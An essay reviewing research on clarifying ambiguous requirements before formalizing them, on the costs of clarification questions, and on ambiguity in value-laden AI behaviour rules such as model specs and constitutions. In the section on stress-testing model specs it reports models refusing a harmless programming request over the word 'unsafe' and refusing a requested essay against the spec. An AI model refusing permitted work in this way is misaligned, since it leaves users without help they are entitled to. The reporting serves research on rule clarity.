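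ClarifySTL misses both errors because it rechecks the sentence but not the final formula. Across the two benchmarks, its final formulas gave the same result as the reference formulas on 82.7% and 84.9% of sampled runs. This was better than any competitor, but the formulas still disagreed on more than 15% of runs. These figures include both requirements that were clear from the start and ones that needed a question.

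*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) also found that good answers don't guarantee a good formalization. The study used 189 programming tasks that each required a specification in Lean, a language whose compiler can check proofs. One model asked questions about each task, with a limit of either three or ten, and wrote a clearer description, which a second model translated into Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions as the developer. It could see the correct specification but couldn't quote it.

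In the best case, with Sonnet 4.6 asking the questions and GPT-5.6 writing the Lean, the share of correct specifications rose by 6.3 points to 65.6%. About a third were still wrong, even though the answers came from a simulated developer who could see the right specification. When Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it solved fewer tasks with questions than without. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 had the best results without questions, but it also did worse when the other model could ask up to ten. Most of the losses were in the postconditions, which describe what a correct result looks like.

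Some specifications failed because they weren't valid Lean, and the compiler catches those. A wrong specification that compiles is more dangerous, because nothing in it signals an error. Among the specifications that compiled, the share of correct ones rose in six of the eight combinations of models and question limits. This suggests that the questions often produced useful information, some of which the second model failed to express in Lean. Longer, more detailed descriptions may be harder to translate.

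The user's answers can help catch such errors if the program keeps them. When a developer rejects a run in which the autopilot comes back on by itself, that run becomes a test for every later version of the formula. A program can evaluate the formula on that run immediately, without asking the user another question or using a model to judge the result. In the ClarifySTL example, one question about x2 staying at 0.9 after second 100 would have given the system a test that its final formula fails.

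## What clarification costs the user, and when it is worth it

Every clarification question takes up someone's time, but the number of questions doesn't show how much. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, count four burdens separately: interrupting a person, the time the person needs to answer, the delay while a task waits, and the program's own search for the answer. A question that the program withdraws before anyone reads it counts only as an interruption. With formal requirements, the person may also need to know the logic or the machine, a wrong answer can produce a wrong formula, and the check that prompted the question uses computing power.

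### Rounds and expertise in ClarifySTL

Fang and colleagues, who built ClarifySTL, treat the number of rounds of detection, questioning and rewriting as a sign of how much labour the system demands. On one of the two benchmarks, the complete system took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement. The researchers then replaced its parts, one at a time, with a plain prompt containing a few examples:

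| Part replaced by a plain prompt | Rounds | Formula symbols correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 67.1 |
| Writing questions about vagueness | 6.5 | 62.2 |
| Writing questions about ambiguity | 6.0 | 61.3 |
| Detecting vagueness | 2.3 | 58.9 |
| Detecting ambiguity | 2.9 | 56.8 |

Worse questions led to over 60% more rounds of clarification and still produced worse formulas, partly because people answered them less accurately. There were fewer rounds when detection was worse, but only because the system missed defects, so fewer rounds are an improvement only if the formulas are correct.

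Most of the improvement seems to come from the first round of clarification. ClarifySTL's accuracy was 84.3% after the initial clarification alone. After the full process, human judges put it between 91.5% and 98.4%, depending on the benchmark and the type of defect.

The number of clarification rounds doesn't measure how long users spend answering. The people who answered in the experiment were specialists in the logic, and even their answers to the same requirement sometimes led to different formulas. A nurse or a pilot would know less about the logic but more about the machine, so the experiment doesn't show whether their answers would be better or worse.

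Good wording can reduce the expertise users need to answer a question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software agents, finds that answerable questions tend to concern observable behaviour, keep to a suitable technical level and avoid internal details that users wouldn't know. A dialysis nurse can probably say whether the fluid is allowed to be exactly 40 °C, but not whether two variables in the schema always have the same value.

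### What happened when real people answered

The most direct measurements of user effort come from a small study in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024). The study tested TiCoder, which finds inputs on which candidate programs differ and asks the user what should happen. Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, each time looking for the one correct program among five. In one version they saw all five programs at once. In the other two, they first answered questions about two test cases, either by saying whether a proposed output was right or by typing the output themselves, and their answers eliminated some of the programs.

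| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | Typing the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Both kinds of question significantly reduced workload, but only the yes-or-no version significantly improved correctness. The differences in time could be due to chance, but answering questions didn't make the tasks noticeably longer, probably because people had fewer programs left to read. The researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the five programs, so a tool whose questions eliminate fewer would help less. Nine of the 15 participants worked in academia, although *Intent Formalization* (2026) later described all 15 as professional developers.

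The form of the question affected how often people made mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to type the output typed 3. A wrong answer like this eliminates the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it, so yes-or-no questions may be less safe than this result suggests. They recommend letting users skip a question when they are unsure.

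People at work may not answer a clarification question at all. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days. An assistant in their code editor offered suggestions at three moments. When it classified a prompt as ambiguous, the developers opened 46% of its suggestions, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%. Just after they rejected an edit by the AI, they dismissed 62%. After a commit, which records a finished piece of work, they opened 52%.

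Only 35 of the 229 offers followed an ambiguous prompt, and the offers covered code quality as well as help with the prompt. The 46% is therefore only a rough guide to how people would treat clarification questions. Still, it suggests that a requirements tool needs a plan for unanswered questions. The safest plan is to mark the requirement as unresolved, because silently using the default reading brings back the original problem.

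Clarification can have a less obvious cost after the user has answered. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the others received it immediately. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated at the start.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
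|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked less. They accepted a fault more often in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than in a part that no question had covered (43%). For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock personally and follow the answer, but recommend a lock that arrives a week after the deadline.

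Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers made the recommendations fit people's preferences, whereas people who weren't asked received options chosen at random. The share of faults that people explicitly named fell from 38% to 30%, which could be chance. But ClarifySTL's own example shows the danger for requirements. Its formula gets the start of the 30 seconds wrong, and someone who has just answered a question about that very point has every reason to think it is settled. The time set aside for clarification should therefore include checking the final formula against at least one concrete situation.

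None of these three studies involved formal requirements. In VERIMED, a model did the clarifying and users saw only the result. In the experiments with CONTRA and ClarifyCodeBench, the answers came from the benchmark, not from people. These experiments measure how many questions a tool asks and how many are relevant, but not how long people would take to answer or when they would give up.

### When a question is worth asking

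Not asking can also create work for the user. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined records of real programming sessions and found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts. Many of those corrections probably had nothing to do with unclear wording, but they show how much correcting users can end up doing after the model has acted.

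A simple rule compares the two costs. Let p be the chance that the default reading is wrong, L the loss if it is, and k the cost of the question. A question is worth asking if

`p × L > k`

The rule is a special case of the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work published in 1956 and 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the value of a question as the expected result of acting after the answer minus the expected result of acting now. With two readings and a reliable answer, acting now has an expected loss of p × L and acting after the answer has none, so the value of the question is p × L. Asking is worthwhile when that value exceeds k. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow a similar rule in conversation, asking when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would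 choose with full information.

This example applies the rule to two unclear requirements, using invented numbers. The first doesn't say whether a screen should list the newest or oldest messages first. The second leaves an alarm limit unclear.

| | Order of messages | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the default is wrong | 30% | 2% |
| Loss if it is wrong | 5 minutes to change it | 100 hours of redesign and testing |
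| Expected loss | 1.5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Cost of the question | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Ask if the chance of error exceeds | 60% | 0.05% |
| Decision | Use the default | Ask |

The default for the messages is 15 times as likely to be wrong as the default for the alarm, but asking about it would waste time. Asking about the alarm is worthwhile even though its default is probably right, and the 100 hours don't include any harm to a patient. A single entropy threshold therefore can't suit both requirements. Dong and colleagues tested their version of the rule on tasks with different stakes, including guessing an animal (worth 1 point) and diagnosing a disease (worth 10). It matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but the researchers assigned the cost of a question instead of measuring it.

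The best default is sometimes a less likely reading. If the wording allows two alarm limits, the stricter one may be the better choice until someone answers, because an unnecessary alarm usually does less harm than a missing one.

People's mistakes change the calculation. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses an agent that can ask a question at a fixed cost but may receive a wrong answer. If ε is the chance of a wrong answer, and the program always follows the answer, the rule becomes

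`p × L > k + ε × L`

For the alarm limit, when ε is 1%, asking takes 3 minutes and carries an expected loss of 1 hour, which is still less than the 2 hours expected without asking. When ε is 3%, the total for asking rises to just over 3 hours, which is worse than using the default. It still makes sense to ask about alarms and then confirm the answer, especially if it contradicts the default. A second question about a concrete situation takes a few minutes and could catch a misunderstanding.

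The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance that the majority reading is wrong. If four of five formulas agree, p is not necessarily 20%, because the split reflects how the model tends to interpret the sentence, not what the author meant. For example, if engineers are evenly split over whether to include endpoints but the model nearly always includes them, the estimate from the samples may be about 1% when the actual risk is closer to 50%. Translation errors can instead push the estimate too high, making a clear sentence look risky.

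Small samples make this worse. If all five formulas agree, the estimated risk is zero, so the rule would never allow a question, however large the loss. For the alarm limit, about 6,000 formulas would have to agree before we could be reasonably confident that the model writes another reading less than 0.05% of the time, and that rate may differ from the chance that the user meant another reading.

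Past answers are a better guide. If authors had rejected the default in 6 of 40 questions about endpoints, 15% would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that they'd reject it in the next one. A team would also need to ask about a few requirements that the check hadn't flagged, because its records would otherwise omit the ambiguities that the check misses. The exact estimate hardly matters for safety limits, because the break-even point is so low that any plausible second reading justifies a question.

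### What the check costs to run

Hall and Eiers took five samples for each of 64 requirements, or 320 formalizations in total. Comparing every pair takes at most 20 solver queries per requirement, or 1,280 in total. Comparing each new formula with only one member of each existing group would take at most 656, because the 52 requirements that produced five equivalent formulas would need only eight queries each. Rewriting the 12 flagged requirements and checking them again adds at least 60 more formalizations.

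The next table scales these numbers up to 1,000 requirements. It is only an illustration, since VERIMED's flag rate of 18.8% comes from one specification.

| | 64 requirements | 1,000 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Formalizations | 320 | 5,000 |
| Solver queries, at most | 1,280 | 20,000 |
| Flagged requirements | 12 | about 188 |

A sample of 64 is consistent with a rate of about 110 to 300 flags per 1,000, even for very similar requirements. The rate for other kinds of text may fall well outside that range, as it did for the long sections of driving law in Saha and colleagues' experiment.

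If each flag led to one three-minute question, 188 flags would take someone about nine and a half hours. If each flag took 3.7 such rounds, as in ClarifySTL, the total would be nearly 35 hours. The computing would probably cost less than that person's time. At an assumed ten cents per formalization, 5,000 formalizations would cost $500, and the solver queries would add little.

Going from 5 samples to 29 would produce almost six times as many formalizations, but the extra false alarms could be a bigger burden than the extra computing, because people have to deal with them.

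### Asking fewer questions

Many questions are avoidable because the answer is already available. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were requests for confirmation before an action, which can be useful. A check like CONTRA's, which rejects questions that the text already answers, should remove many of the others.

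A program can also search other documents before it asks, but each failed search makes the next one less promising. Wang and colleagues calculate by how much. Let r be the chance that the documents contain the answer, and s the chance that one search finds it if they do. After n failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

`r s (1 − s)ⁿ ÷ (1 − r + r (1 − s)ⁿ)`

If r is 50% and s is 60%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 8%. Eventually, asking becomes a better choice than searching again. While waiting for the reply, the program can translate other requirements, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

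It is reasonable to ask the remaining questions in order of expected loss per minute of answering time, largest first, so the alarm limit comes well before the order of messages. Wang and colleagues show that when only a person can supply the answers and the agents have no other work, it is best to answer the most urgent question first. When agents can search or work on something else, the best order depends on all the waiting questions, so no method of scoring each task separately always gives the best order. Their method, which compares tasks in pairs, cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% relative to three standard rules in 864 artificial cases, where the costs of human attention were again assumed.

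Merging questions can save more time than ranking them. If 30 requirements contain a range with unclear endpoints, one question about the convention could replace at least 30 separate ones. But one answer may not suit every case. If the engineers decide that all ranges include both endpoints, that settles the dialysate temperature but makes the two air limits contradict each other at a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. After applying a shared answer, a program should check all the requirements for contradictions and ask separately about the exceptions.

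A fixed limit on the number of questions is easy to apply but less selective. CONTRA asks at most five questions per task, chosen from a list that has passed its earlier checks. Fang and colleagues compared the chosen questions with the full list. Choosing raised the share of questions that were relevant from 21.6% to 45.4%, but reduced the share of necessary questions covered from 50.2% to 38.0%.

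Later questions may also help less. In TiCoder's large-scale test, which used a simulated user, one answer raised GPT-4-turbo's success rate on a set of short Python tasks from 69.8% to 83.9%. Four more answers raised it only to 85.7%. The model is old and the simulated user never made mistakes, but ClarifySTL's results also suggest that the first answer helps most.

For safety requirements, a limit on questions should apply to each sitting, not to the total. ClarifyCodeBench includes a score that penalizes one round too many as much as one too few. When two questions are necessary, either mistake lowers the score from 1 to 0.73. That may be fair for programming exercises, but a missed question about an alarm can do far more harm than an unnecessary one. Questions left over at the end of a sitting should stay on the list, and the requirements they concern should still be treated as unresolved.

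Grouping questions into sittings also reduces interruptions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. At the bug-fixing rate, recovering from 188 separate questions would take 31 to 47 hours, compared with about two hours for ten sittings. Engineers may already have little attention to spare. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, half said both that the agents reduced their workload and that at least five supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. A natural time for a sitting is after an engineer finishes drafting a group of requirements, much as developers in the study by Kuo and colleagues were most willing to look at suggestions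 after a commit.

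## Rules that contain value words, including rules for AI behaviour

Some unclear words get past a disagreement check however many samples it takes. Suppose a company's rule for its chatbot is "If a request is harmful, the assistant must refuse it." The schema has two true-or-false variables, *harmful* and *refuse*, and a model writes three formulas:

- `harmful → refuse`
- `¬refuse → ¬harmful`
- `¬(harmful ∧ ¬refuse)`

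Each formula forbids only the case where a request is harmful and the assistant doesn't refuse it. The formulas are equivalent, so the solver finds no witness, the semantic entropy is zero and the rule passes as clear. The rule would probably pass a round-trip check too, because a model would translate the variable *harmful* back into the word "harmful".

People disagree a lot about what is harmful. The formulas don't show this disagreement because each one replaces "harmful" with the same undefined variable. "Reasonable", "fair" and "appropriate" cause the same problem.

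### The dispute returns when someone applies the rule

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. Suppose three readers accept the formula `harmful → refuse`. The first counts only physical harm, the second adds emotional harm, and the third adds damage to someone's reputation. The assistant then fulfils four requests:

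| Request | First reader | Second reader | Third reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for making a poison gas at home | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| A cruel message to a former partner | Allowed | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| A truthful article about a builder's fraud | Allowed | Allowed | Breaks the rule |
| A recipe for sponge cake | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

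The message and the article do the work of witnesses, but a solver couldn't have produced either of them from the formulas.

A more detailed schema would help somewhat. If it had separate variables for the three kinds of harm, one model might write `physical → refuse` and another `(physical ∨ emotional) → refuse`. The solver would then return a request that is emotionally but not physically harmful, and the company could decide whether the assistant should refuse it.

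This resolves the ambiguity between kinds of harm, but the vagueness remains. Readers who agree to count emotional harm can still disagree about whether blunt criticism of someone's poem causes it. If emotional harm is defined as "serious distress", they can disagree about what counts as serious. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on the same difficulty in law, where rules for interpreting other rules also use general terms that need interpretation.

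Value words like "harmful" are harder to make precise than words like "soon". A requirement's author can replace "soon" with "within five seconds", but no number can replace "harmful", and the people affected by the rule may reject whatever definition its author chooses.

Verification doesn't help either. A proof that the assistant refuses every request for which *harmful* is true would still hold if the component that sets this variable marked a request for poison gas instructions as harmless.

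### Comparing judgements on cases

The alternative is to compare how people or models apply the rule. Several judges separately decide whether the same case complies with the rule, and any disagreement identifies a case on which readers differ. Someone has to find cases that are likely to reveal a difference, as when comparing programs by running them.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each judge two questions, whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Let q be 1 if the judge answers yes to the first and 0 otherwise, and let q′ be the same for the second. The judge's verdict is

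`x = (q + 1 − q′) ÷ 2`

and if x̄ is the average verdict, the disagreement on that case is

`4x̄(1 − x̄)`

This ranges from 0, when all the judges give the same definite verdict, to 1. The rule's score is the average over all the cases.

The second question matters when a rule doesn't quite cover a case. One of their examples is a rule that students can't use AI for their homework, applied to a student who has an AI quiz her on the course material. Ten judges might answer in any of these ways:

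| Answers | Average verdict | Disagreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten say the rule permits it | 1 | 0 | None |
| Five say it permits it, five say it prohibits it | 0.5 | 1 | Judges differ from one another |
| All ten say it does neither | 0.5 | 1 | Each judge is undecided |

The last two rows have the same score but need different remedies. The school has to choose between two readings of the rule in the second-to-last row, and fill a gap in the rule in the last row.

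A yes-or-no question would hide this difference, since undecided judges would have to pick a side. Models asked about values are often undecided. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. These two answers made up 48% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. With only the two values to choose from, the same models would have seemed to have firm priorities.

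### Stress-testing OpenAI's rules

The companies that build chatbots govern them with long documents full of value words, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In October 2025, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for requests on which such documents give poor guidance (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*).

The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. For each pair, a model wrote a request that a chatbot couldn't answer without favouring one value over the other. It then wrote two more versions, each from a user who clearly favours one of the two values. In one example, the user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve the company's computing costs, with no caveats. Doing the task as asked conflicts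 with the interests of the business. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and placed every model's response on it. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gives the larger figure. The researchers called disagreement high at 1.5 or above, a level reached, for example, when six models score 5 and six score 2.

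To find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in the Model Spec, they gave three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the whole document and the responses of five OpenAI models. A response failed if most judges found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear. The researchers were most interested in requests on which all five models failed, which they call frequent non-compliance:

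| Requests | All five models failed |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all requests | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 5.1% |
| Lowest range of disagreement | 0.7% |
| Highest range of disagreement | 9.7% |

The first two rows give the lower end of the paper's headline range of 5 to 13 times, and the last two give the upper end. Zhang and colleagues argue that varied responses should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable. If all of them still fail, the problem may be in the document.

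That is a sensible way to decide which parts of the document to read first, but it doesn't prove those parts are faulty. A hard request could make models both disagree and fail, even under a well-written rule. The measure is also slightly circular, because an "unclear" verdict counts as a failure. Even in the highest range, at least one model passed on more than 90% of the requests.

The result also depends heavily on the judges. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail a response, the 9.7% would have been 49.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the responses and o3 to 35.5%. The two agreed on 67.5% of the responses, compared with about 51% expected by chance at those rates. Agreement among all three judges was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues checked the disputed verdicts and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the document rather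 than to mistakes.

### Ambiguity, conflict and training

When models respond differently to the same request, the wording of a rule is only one possible reason. The study has examples of several others:

| What happened | Example | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges split over one response and one principle | A science curriculum leaves out evolution at a parent's request, and judges differ on whether it is factually reliable | Ambiguity | Define the term or add an example |
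| Every available response breaks some principle | Helping with risky research breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks "assume best intentions" | Conflict | State which principle comes first |
| The right response is clear, but some models don't give it | Larger models refuse a harmless programming request because it contains the technical term "unsafe" | Training | Correct the models |
| Responses differ and all comply | Some refusals to explain how to build a gun suggest other ways to stay safe, and others don't | The rules allow both | None, unless one response is clearly better |

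Conflict is probably overrepresented, because the researchers designed every request to set two values against each other. Defining "best intentions" more precisely wouldn't settle such a case if both principles still applied.

Training affects disagreements between models most when the models come from different companies. Only OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, so a disagreement between Claude and Grok is hardly evidence about that document. The Claude models favoured ethical responsibility and OpenAI's favoured efficiency, which may reflect their training data as much as any written rule. Some differences come from outside the model. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology because Anthropic runs a separate filter for biological risks.

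A useful test is to show the judges the same response and ask whether it satisfies each principle separately. If they disagree about a principle, it is probably ambiguous. If they agree about each principle but no response satisfies all of them, the principles conflict.

Comparing models can also miss a problem, because models may agree even when a rule is unclear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. But the Model Spec also tells models to present perspectives from across the range of opinion, and it includes an example of a model helping a tobacco company with a business plan. The judges found that the refusals broke the Model Spec's rules.

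### Borrowing methods from the courts

Courts have long had to apply loosely worded rules. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a study, first released in September 2025, that adapts two legal methods to rules for AI. One method is to give the judges instructions for interpreting a rule, and the other is to rewrite the rule.

The researchers took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and turned each into a duty, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models judged whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied. The researchers measured disagreement as the entropy of the models' yes-or-no verdicts, calculated as it was for groups of formulas. The entropy is 0 when the panel is unanimous and nearly 1 when it splits three to two.

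For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for two of these rules. One requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

These figures probably overstate how much the judges disagreed about equality or humanity's benefit, because most conversations have nothing to do with either. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and the answer doesn't mention equality, it is unclear whether the answer breaks the equality rule. Anthropic's original principles avoided this problem because a model used them to choose the better of two responses. Turning them into rules that every response must follow may have created much of the disagreement the study measured.

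The 12 interpretation prompts come from canons of construction, the rules of thumb that courts use to read laws. One prompt tells the judge to interpret the rule narrowly and keep to its text, another tells it to interpret the rule broadly in light of its purpose, and the rest are more specific. The researchers tried all 12 on the five rules the models had disagreed on most, using 5,000 conversations.

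The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, without an interpretation prompt. But no single prompt worked for every rule. Most of the 12 prompts helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one removed more disagreement than it introduced.

A shared method of interpretation doesn't make the verdicts right. Judges who all read a rule narrowly may agree that a response complies, when the same judges reading it broadly might agree that it doesn't. Someone still has to choose the method, and giving the judges no method isn't neutral, because all five models tended towards broad interpretations by default.

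### Rewriting until the judges agree

For the second method, the researchers created 12 judges from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, by giving it each interpretation prompt in turn. They then gave a smaller model a rule and three cases on which these judges had disagreed, and it wrote ten new versions of the rule. The program kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement fell below 0.01.

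This sometimes produced rules that fit little beyond the example cases. For example, a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity became a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The judges may well have agreed on whether a response contained a song, but that agreement would not show whether the response followed the original rule.

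The researchers therefore also trained the smaller model with a reward for staying close to the original text. If D is the average entropy and S is the similarity between the two texts, from 0 to 1, the reward is

`0.8 × (1 − D) + 0.2 × S`

Agreement among the judges still affects the score much more than similarity to the original rule. On cases where the original rule has an entropy of 0.9, the unchanged rule scores 0.28, while a rule with no resemblance to it scores 0.8 if all the judges apply it the same way.

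In practice, the trained model mostly made small changes. The researchers selected the best version of each rule from those that most of seven human annotators thought had kept the original meaning. They then measured its entropy on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
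| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

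The first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. An answer about a spreadsheet clearly doesn't condone torture, so it complies with the new rule. This probably explains much of the improvement, which is real if the rule's author always meant silence to be acceptable. But the new rule is weaker. If a user praises torture and the assistant changes the subject, the response arguably breaks the original rule and satisfies the new one. As when a model rewrites a device requirement, lower disagreement doesn't show that the rule still means what its author intended.

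It also doesn't show that other judges would agree, because the 12 judges were one model with 12 prompts and shared its habits of interpretation. For example, the five different models disagreed about the equality rule in more than 85% of conversations, but it was among the five most stable rules when Qwen2.5-32B applied it with different prompts. Different models, or people, might still disagree about the rewritten rules.

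Ho and colleagues list rule refinement that aims at more than consistency among the open questions in the field.

### When open wording is deliberate

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the aim of getting model judges to agree. They argue that when models disagree about what benefits humanity, the disagreement reflects a moral choice on which reasonable people differ, and that rewriting the rule until the models agree makes that choice without anyone being accountable for it. They would be more worried if the models had all agreed from the start, because users would then see no sign that there was a choice.

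Rule writers sometimes leave wording open on purpose. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, describe its content rules as deliberately flexible so that moderators can deal with situations nobody foresaw. Very specific rules can also create loopholes. Under flexible rules, however, two moderators may make opposite decisions about the same post, and both decisions may be consistent with the rules.

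If a rule is too open, people can't tell what it requires of them and officials can enforce it selectively. American courts can strike down a criminal law for this reason. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues also tested a common political argument for open wording, that it helps opponents to support the same text. They scored the ambiguity of statements from four public online discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. The more ambiguous statements did not win wider support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with ambiguous statements, and opponents were hardly more likely to accept them. These results weaken the case for open wording in ordinary public debate, though it may still hold for diplomats drafting a treaty.

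Those ambiguity scores came from simulated judges, which are an imperfect substitute for people. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues compared the two on 20 university speech policies, each applied to 20 cases based on real disputes. For every policy, they recruited 30 American adults, evenly divided among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. With so few policies, the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.75. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked much worse.

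Models can help find the cases worth arguing about, but matching answers from models can't replace agreement among the people affected. For example, students and administrators may disagree about a speech policy that every model applies the same way.

Whether to rewrite a rule should depend on why the judges disagree. If the rule's author has a definite intention that the wording fails to express, such as always having meant to allow silence about torture, rewriting is clearly better. If the author wants someone to use discretion, the rule should say who that is. If a company leaves the whole decision to "the assistant", it hasn't decided what the assistant should do.

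Sometimes the judges only need to see more of the existing text. O'Herlihy and Català had a model review 37,286 moderation decisions three times, with increasingly detailed versions of the same community rules. The share of decisions it treated as ambiguous fell by 10.8 percentage points. They also propose automating decisions only in groups where at least 90% are defensible under the rules and no more than 15% are ambiguous. In their data, this would have automated 78.6% of decisions and left the rest to people. Reddit hadn't deployed the system, and a single small model made all the assessments, so moderators should check a sample before relying on it.

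Decisions about specific cases can clarify a rule without settling every future case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends adding such decisions, made by humans and drawn from different contexts and cultures, to an AI's principles. For the chatbot rule, the company could define physical harm in some detail, then publish its decisions on the cruel message and the article about the builder, with reasons. A named person would decide any new request that resembles neither, and the company would add that decision to the list. The company could then test every later version of the assistant on those cases, and anyone who disagreed with a decision would know what to challenge.
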